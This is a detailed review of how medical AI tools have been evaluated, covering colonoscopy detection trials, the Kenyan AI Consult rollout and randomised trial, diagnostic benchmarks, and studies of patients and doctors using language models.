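Most trials of AI in colonoscopy, like the early reports from MASAI, have gone no further than measuring detection. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The software watches the video and draws a box around anything that looks like an adenoma. The usual main outcome is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

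*Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a typical early trial from the review by Lam and colleagues. It randomised 1,058 patients in China to colonoscopy with or without the detection software. The adenoma detection rate was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it, a difference of 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 14), so the software clearly helped doctors find adenomas in more patients.

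Most of the adenomas that doctors found with the software were small. They found 185 adenomas of 5 mm or less, compared with 102 in the control group. For larger adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, the numbers were 77 and 58, a difference that could be due to chance. The software group also had 114 hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, compared with 52 in the control group.

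Corley and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death*, found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate went with a 3% lower risk of later cancer among that doctor's patients. This gives some reason to think that finding more adenomas will prevent cancer, but those doctors did not have AI. A doctor with a high rate probably inspects the bowel slowly and thoroughly, and so also finds the large, flat growths that others miss. Software that raises the rate by pointing out very small growths may not give the same protection. It does lead to more removals, each with a small risk of bleeding, and more patients returning for check-ups.

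Counting cancers would settle this, but it would take a very large trial. If five in 1,000 people develop bowel cancer in the years after a colonoscopy, a trial would need about 140,000 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to four in 1,000. A more practical option is to make large or otherwise high-risk adenomas the main outcome. That would still be a substitute for cancer, but a better one than a count made up mostly of tiny adenomas.

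The existing trials are hard to pool. Ceccarelli and colleagues had six colonoscopy trials that all measured adenoma detection, but decided against combining them because the software, the doctors' experience and the patients differed too much.

### What happens when the AI is switched off

Colonoscopy also provides the best-known evidence of a harm that an ordinary trial would miss. Doctors who get used to the boxes on the screen may become worse at finding adenomas without them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, whether a doctor used AI depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those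 performed without it in the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The strongest rival explanation is workload. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction of AI and 1,382 in the three months after, 734 of them with AI. Doctors doing 74% more examinations may hurry. The patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI,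 which would be easier to reverse but no better for the patients examined on those days.

Whatever caused the fall, the study shows a problem with the usual trial design. After the software arrived, the same centres had a detection rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. A trial comparing only these later examinations would suggest that AI added about 3 percentage points, although that gap is small enough to be chance. Yet both rates were below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before the software arrived. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, and the same doctors treat both groups, the harm lowers the control group's results and makes the AI look better.

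Randomising whole centres would avoid this, because the control doctors would never use the software. The trial could also measure any loss of skill directly by switching off the AI for a week every few months and comparing detection rates in both sets of centres. It would need to run for a year or more, because nobody knows how quickly such a loss develops or how long it lasts.

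## What happened when a general-purpose model was tested in stages in Kenyan clinics?

Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used AI Consult since February 2024. The tool comments on whatever a clinician writes about any patient, from a baby with a cold to an adult with chest pain, whereas the stethoscope, the mammogram reader and the polyp detector each looked for one condition or a few. By the summer of 2024 it ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model made by OpenAI. Penda's staff and outside researchers have studied it through an audit, interviews, a review of records, a rollout to half the clinicians and a randomised trial.

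### A button that confident clinicians skipped

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer. Clinical officers train for three years, complete a year's internship, and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda built decision trees into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to treatment guidelines then rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the trees covered only some common conditions, and Penda wanted a tool that could comment on all of them.

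Officers used the first version of AI Consult by clicking a button during the visit and choosing what kind of feedback they wanted. After testing the prompts away from patients, Penda switched the tool on, and its quality team audited 100 random cases from early use. The team found no harmful advice. On a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), it gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and it could not judge the remaining response because the notes had too little detail.

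A second review was much less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 30 Kenyan doctors assessed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug or a serious diagnosis left out. Some mistakes came from missing local knowledge. The model interpreted "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

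If 7.8% of responses were also harmful by the audit team's standards, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries. So the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Penda's team was judging its own product, but some of the doctors may have been too strict. The doctors rated 37 responses as major safety concerns, though for ten of these only one reviewer gave that rating. A later check found that many of the 37 were judgement calls, and that in most the model had failed to correct a mistake rather than introduced one. If only those 37 count as harmful, the chance of finding none among 99 is about 8%.

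The doctors also compared each officer's notes before and after the advice. Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), whereas officers acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made care safer. Part of this gap may reflect how the reviewers counted rather than a preference for bad advice. When the model endorsed a wrong drug that the officer had already chosen, the drug would have stayed in the notes with or without the model. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

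Penda decided to go further before it had these results. It advertised for the reviewers on 30 January 2025, the day it began rolling out the second version, and the paper appeared in March 2026. Penda based its decision largely on the 100-case audit. No regulator required more, and Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board later decided that the product was outside its remit.

Early live use did show that officers often didn't use the tool. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Korom and colleagues put uptake at about 60%, perhaps because they counted a later period. In interviews, officers said they skipped the button when a case looked familiar or the internet connection was slow. Because the tool gave advice only when asked, it couldn't catch the mistakes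 of officers who felt confident enough not to ask.

### Green, yellow and red

Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically. In the second version, ready in January 2025, the model checks the record each time an officer finishes a section, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert pops up to warn of a possible danger to the patient. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to follow it.

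Much of the testing was about when the model should interrupt the officer. At first, the model checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. In another early version, closing one red alert triggered a new check of a half-written section, which produced another red alert, and so on. The green tick was a late addition, because without it officers waited in case a warning was coming.

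Penda set the alert thresholds by rewriting the instructions and examples in the prompt. It had missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because officers need these signs to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. These alerts were often correct, but officers would have had to drastically change how they took notes to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

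One fault appeared only in live use. When officers across the network used the tool at the same time, responses slowed so much that the advice arrived too late. Penda's staff discovered this by watching officers at work, and its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

In the first month, officers also ignored many of the alerts they saw. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, it ran the model silently for officers without access and logged the alerts they would have received. The share started at 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts had made little difference. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

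### Fewer errors in the notes

The rollout was also a study. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, and selected the 108 doctors who judged the quality of care. Those doctors read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

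From March, when the coaching was under way, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%) than those without it. In the first month, before the coaching, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and by March officers also had more practice and the software was faster. Still, the larger reduction from March suggests that the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool as well as on the model.

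Raters identified these errors from the officers' notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) object that raters cannot see what an officer missed or did not record. Their own study in Nigeria used laboratory tests and doctors at the clinics instead. The objection matters here because AI Consult prompted officers to write more. By the end of the rollout, their typical note had about 600 characters, against 490 in the other group. The largest improvement, 32% fewer errors, was in history-taking, where raters could most easily mistake a fuller note for a better examination.

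The raters also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 for whether a visit contained an error. They did not know which group a note came from, so their disagreement should not have favoured either group, but it does make any single "error" rating doubtful.

Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group (p = 0.23). Only 39% of patients answered. The published figures imply that the doctors saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most patients whose treatment they judged wrong must have recovered anyway. Many would have had colds and other illnesses that pass on their own.

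Patients can respond favourably to bad care. Of those who received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% looked for help elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted.

Penda also received 12 safety reports, seven of them from the AI group, and concluded that AI Consult's advice had not caused harm in any of the cases. Two of the patients died. One was an infant with low oxygen. AI Consult had recommended oxygen in several red alerts, but the alerts were unreliable in those first weeks, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain in the group without access. AI Consult had also raised several red alerts about this patient, but it was running in silent mode, so nobody could see them.

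That second death shows an ethical problem with silent running, which researchers usually regard as harmless because it leaves care unchanged. About 40% of visits in that group ended with a red alert, so an alert would not have singled this patient out, though the hidden warning looks decisive in hindsight.

### The randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the design or analysis. The researchers used cluster randomisation, assigning 52 of 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to AI Consult and the other 51 to the same record system without it.

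By 16 July the officers had seen 9,691 enrolled patients. Research assistants, who did not know which group a patient was in, phoned on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only 90 people. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

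Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the tool, though a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

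The notes improved again. The panel assessed 2,000 visits, and with AI the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Consultations were slightly longer with AI, but the median was 11 minutes in both groups. In the rollout study, the median had been about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

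Agweyu and colleagues regard the ratings as strong evidence of better care. The evidence on what officers did is weaker. Among feverish patients, 42% with AI and 46% without it received correct antibiotic treatment, a difference that chance could easily explain. New diagnoses of high blood pressure, treatment for malaria and care of malnourished children did not clearly differ either, although some of these groups were small. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some notes may have improved more than the care did. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with 4 cents to run the model, which is one sign of a real change. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

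PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the plan from the non-profit that sponsored the trial, included plans to examine prescriptions of antibiotics and malaria drugs, patients' views of their care, and whether officers referred more or fewer patients for advanced care. The published list of secondary outcomes does not include referrals.

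The report gives the model's settings and a link to the full prompt. It lists the version as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but patients began joining on 22 April, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is wrong. CONSORT-AI recommends reporting the version to prevent this uncertainty.

### Alerts that officers half followed

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

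The doctors considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers followed the model's advice fully in 195 cases, so the doctors must have judged at least 521 of the 805 departures from it, or 65%, unjustified. In this sample, officers' freedom to overrule the model, which is meant to protect patients from its mistakes, much more often meant that patients missed out on good advice.

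The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to measure its effect in ordinary care. That choice may have reduced the benefit, since officers had responded little to alerts before Penda began coaching them.

A wrong setting in the record system also gave some control officers access to AI Consult for a short time, but this affected only 45 visits, about 1% of the control group, so it can't have hidden much of an effect. The officers' earlier experience with the tool is a more serious concern. All of Penda's officers could use the first version in 2024, and half had just spent up to 11 weeks with the second. The trial assigned officers afresh, so many in the control group had probably used the second version. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the model's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, a sign that they were learning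 to avoid common mistakes. If those later assigned to the control group retained what they had learned, the trial compared officers using AI Consult with officers who had already learned from it.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

By simple count, slightly more patients had a treatment failure with AI, but the adjusted ratio suggests fewer did. Both results can be correct if the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

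| | With AI: patients | With AI: failures | Without AI: patients | Without AI: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 6 (0.6%) | 3,000 | 24 (0.8%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 96 (2.4%) | 4,000 | 64 (1.6%) |

In each clinic, AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter. The overall failure rate is still higher with AI because most of the patients treated with AI went to clinic A, where failure is more common with or without it.

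Patients in the real trial were also unevenly spread. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because the patients were sicker, the simple count would make AI look worse than it was. A few officers with many patients and many failures could have the same effect. This kind of imbalance is the most likely explanation, but that is an inference, because the trial's tables do not break down failures by clinic and group.

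The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model with little data behind it. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, about two each, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tool from differences between officers. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

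Press coverage gave readers conflicting impressions. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, which Michigan Public (2026) also carried, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant because failures were rare. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. Readers would assume that fewer patients in the AI group had failures, but there were eight more. NPR also implied that the decrease was real but hard to confirm, although the confidence interval includes no effect and even a small increase. The press release, University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gave only the unadjusted rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, so readers might conclude that AI had made outcomes slightly worse. A fair report would give both results and explain that neither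 shows a clear effect.

### How many patients would have been enough?

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in general practice have such a large effect, and those that work by giving advice are especially unlikely to. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would be more plausible and still worthwhile, because it would prevent one treatment failure for every 200 patients at a cost of a few cents per patient.

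The usual approximation for the number of patients needed in each arm is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two arms. The figure 7.85 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 patients per arm. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, it gives 7.85 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800. Halving the difference makes the trial more than four times as large, because the difference is squared.

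Neither figure is adjusted for clustering, which the researchers accounted for by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. With the same adjustment, a trial would need about 16,200 patients per arm, or 32,400 in total, to detect the smaller fall. That is more than three times as many as this trial enrolled.

Rarer outcomes need far larger trials. About 0.4% of control patients died or were admitted to hospital within the 14 days. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would take about 55,000 patients per arm before any allowance for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues used simulations to estimate a total of more than 100,000 patients, which is consistent with this calculation. One of them, Bilal Mateen, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000.

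The researchers decided against extending the trial because of the cost and effort. At the trial's pace, enrolling 139,000 people would have taken more than three years. Penda records about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial based on its routine data could be much faster. But its routine calls reached only 39% of patients during the rollout, while the trial's research assistants reached nearly everyone. If patients who go into hospital are less likely to answer the phone, a huge trial with poor follow-up could produce a precise but wrong result.

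### Which outcome suits a tool for everything?

A trial of a mammogram reader can count cancers, but Agweyu and colleagues describe the choice of a main outcome for a general-purpose tool in primary care as an open question. Measures for any one disease miss most of what the tool does. Only 59 patients in the trial, for example, received a malaria drug. Hospital admissions and deaths cover every disease but are too rare. Treatment failure is more common, but it includes both deaths and coughs that lasted two weeks, and many of the patients would have recovered with any treatment or none. Ratings of notes cover every visit and respond quickly to a change in practice, so they are the easiest measure to improve without helping patients.

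Each step in testing AI Consult relied on a different measure and revealed something that earlier steps had not.

| Step | Main measure | New finding |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of 100 cases | Staff ratings of the advice | Most advice was useful |
| Usage records and interviews | Share of visits in which officers used it | Confident officers didn't ask for help |
| Review of 1,469 records | Doctors' ratings of advice and notes | Some advice was risky, and officers followed some of it |
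| First month of the second version | Response times and unresolved alerts | The tool slowed under load, and officers ignored alerts |
| Rollout study | Errors in notes | Errors fell, most clearly after coaching |
| Randomised trial | Treatment failure within 14 days | A large short-term benefit is unlikely |

A later trial could measure outcomes only in patients for whom the tool could offer important advice. Silent mode lets the model check the first draft of every officer's notes in both groups and identify the same kind of patient in each. The current red alerts are too common for this, but Penda could define a stricter alert. If it flagged 10% of patients and they accounted for half of all treatment failures, their failure rate would be 10%. Detecting a fall to 7.5% would take about 2,000 flagged patients per arm, before allowing for clustering. The model would have to check about 40,000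 visits, but the research assistants would need to phone only 4,000 patients.

This design has its own problems. As officers learned from the tool, their first drafts would improve and trigger fewer alerts, so the flagged patients in the two groups would gradually become less alike. The design would also miss any harm to patients whom the model wrongly rated green, so the researchers would need to follow a random sample of patients rated green.

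## Do language models help doctors and patients as much as their test scores suggest?

People using a language model often do worse than the same model answering alone, and sometimes no better than people without it. In Kenya, for example, clinical officers often disregarded good advice from AI Consult. The gap between the model alone and people using it varies widely with the user and the task, and researchers cannot measure it by testing only the model.

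Researchers can test a medical language model in three ways. The first is to give it a written case and mark its answer. This is cheap, harms nobody and can be repeated thousands of times, but whoever wrote the case has already decided which facts matter. The second is to give the case to a person who may consult the model, and mark that person's answer. This tests whether people give the model the relevant facts and recognise good advice, although a volunteer playing a patient is neither ill nor frightened. The third is to let patients or clinicians use the model in a working clinic. Only this method can show an effect on health, though it may take a very large trial.

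### Models working alone

In October 2026 Microsoft published one of the highest scores so far. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its theories as results arrive (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually puzzling ones. In the earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a second program held the case file and released findings on request.

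Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, repeats TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, not to generalists. The emergency cases partly answer this, since generalists do see patients like those. Another problem is that every journal case has an interesting diagnosis. A system that always favored rare diagnoses would do well on them, but in a clinic, where most headaches are harmless, it would order many needless scans. The study also compared the system with physicians, rather than comparing physicians with and without the system. EconoTimes'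 *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation could not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Other teams have replaced the case file with an actor who plays the patient. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) includes a table of such studies. In one, by Tu and colleagues, a Google model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 78% of consultations, compared with 66% for primary care doctors. In another, by Liévin and colleagues, the model's plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the doctors.

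The doctors in both studies had to consult by typing, which they rarely do. They could not examine the patient, hear a wheeze or notice that someone looked grey. These limits did not put the model at a disadvantage because it works only with text, so the comparison favours it by an unknown amount.

Using real patients' records avoids some of this artificiality. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how they graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. At the first point, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for a physician.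 The model could read only the text of the records, not the scans. The test was an in silico evaluation, despite the headline's "real-world", because o1's answers came too late to affect anyone's care.

Even tests of the model alone can rank models differently. A table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test that uses 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. Across 31 models, the share of cases with potentially severe harm reached 22.2%, and a model's safety score was only moderately related to its score on tests of medical knowledge.

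### A disputed test of emergencies

The answer format can change a score as much as the choice of model. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. Its first independent safety evaluation appeared on 23 February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). For that study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now). It chose a less urgent option than D in 52% of its answers on emergencies.

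Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% is based on only four of the 60 cases, the ones with D as their single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The percentage represents 33 of 64 answers about these cases. On the standard versions, without the added variations, ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong.

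Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 standard cases to six other models. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of their answers on the four emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer in their own words, the figure rose to 50%. But all of these underestimates were advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no letter for that, so the judges counted it as C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report back, and a single-message test cannot score that follow-up.

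In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers where it had to pick a letter.

These findings do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, and same-day advice may be too slow for someone who is struggling to breathe. The findings do mean that 52% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the product fails a person in an emergency. Neither study involved a person who had to describe the symptoms and decide whether to seek care.

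### 1,298 people and ten invented illnesses

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), did include such people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, terrible headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search. Each person worked through up to two scenarios.

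When given the full text of a scenario, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which works out to a little under half of cases.

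On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 scenarios. The chat records show that they named one in about 69 of every 100 when talking with users, and users included one in their final answer in at most about 34. The larger drop therefore came after the model had already made a correct suggestion.

One cause of the first loss was that users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

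The second loss arose because users could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One user explained a decision by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

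Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Scores on multiple-choice questions from medical exams did not predict them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers then had a second language model play the patient. These simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they also had trouble with different scenarios than people did. Developers who test a chatbot on simulated patients may therefore fix the wrong problems.

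The study has weaknesses. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness. Real patients know more about their symptoms than a script contains and have more reason to keep asking questions, but they may also be in too much pain to type. The models tested alone received a doctor's clear description of each scenario, so part of the gap reflects the quality of the description rather than a failure in the conversation. Naming a condition also matters less than knowing whether to call an ambulance, and the models did no measurable harm to that decision compared with an internet search. The models date from 2024, when the researchers collected the data.

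### Doctors as users

Doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging a suggestion. But in the best-known early trial (Goh et al., 2024), physicians scored 76% on diagnosis with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many people concluded that doctors do not know how to use these tools.

Later results make that conclusion look too broad. The table lists the three trials in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* that report scores for doctors without the model, doctors with it, and the model alone. The last column shows how much doctors gained from using the model, as a percentage of the gap between the model's score and the score of doctors without it. A figure of 100% would mean that doctors with the model did as well as the model alone.

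| Trial | Task | Doctors | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management of patients, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

Both trials by Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, so a better model can't explain the difference between 11% and 91%, but the different tasks may. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis has to abandon it to benefit from the model's, whereas a doctor planning treatment can add a step that the model suggests. The choice of cases could also account for much of the difference, since one trial had only six cases and the other five. The cases were summaries of real patients, without the clutter of ordinary medical notes.

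A small gap between a model's performance and its users' performance can also mean that the model could not have helped them much, as in the ALLIANCE trial of Prof. Valmed.

### Chatbots in working clinics

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA with patients in China who were about to see a specialist. PreA asks about the patient's symptoms and history, suggests possible diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to use it alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. Each patient then saw one of 111 specialists from 24 fields. Basu, in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, calls this a pragmatic trial, meaning one run under ordinary working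 conditions.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA without help and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a difference of about two hours per 100 patients. Specialists rated care coordination higher with PreA, at 3.69 against 1.73, and patients found it easier to communicate. Patients who used PreA without help did as well as those who had help.

PreA avoids the two problems that Bean and colleagues found. The chatbot interviews patients, so they do not have to guess which symptoms matter, and a specialist judges its suggestions instead of the patient. This plausibly explains why the trial succeeded, though nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

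However, these measures are all process outcomes. Shortening a consultation by a minute, to three minutes, is an improvement only if the specialist misses nothing as a result. The control group's specialists received no PreA report, so their lower ratings of coordination are unsurprising. A one-page paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit, and a trial comparing PreA with such a questionnaire would show how much the language model adds.

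*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial by some of the same researchers. They developed the chatbot with its intended users, including rural residents. More than 2,100 people took part, and the team's own account, *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, reports significant improvements in health awareness and the quality of consultations. The project also gave people short online lessons before they used the chatbot. Bean's participants had no such preparation, and such lessons might reduce the number of vague opening messages. But greater health awareness does not necessarily make people healthier, and because the lessons themselves taught people about health, the chatbot may account for only part of the improvement.

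In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues measured treatment failure, an outcome closer to patients' health, and found no clear effect. The live trials so far support a narrower claim than the written tests do. Language models can shorten consultations and improve what clinicians write down, but these trials have not shown that patients recover better.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

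These studies don't show whether current models help doctors and patients as much as their test scores suggest. Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, both trials by Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, and AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. More recent studies mostly test the model alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* has a table of eight studies, and the five that are not in the table above give no score for doctors using the model. The scores of models alone have risen, so the gap between those scores and the help people get may even have grown.

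Models with more medical knowledge would not have helped Bean's participants much in identifying their conditions, because the models already named a relevant one 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. But they chose the right action in only 56% of cases, so a better model could improve that advice.

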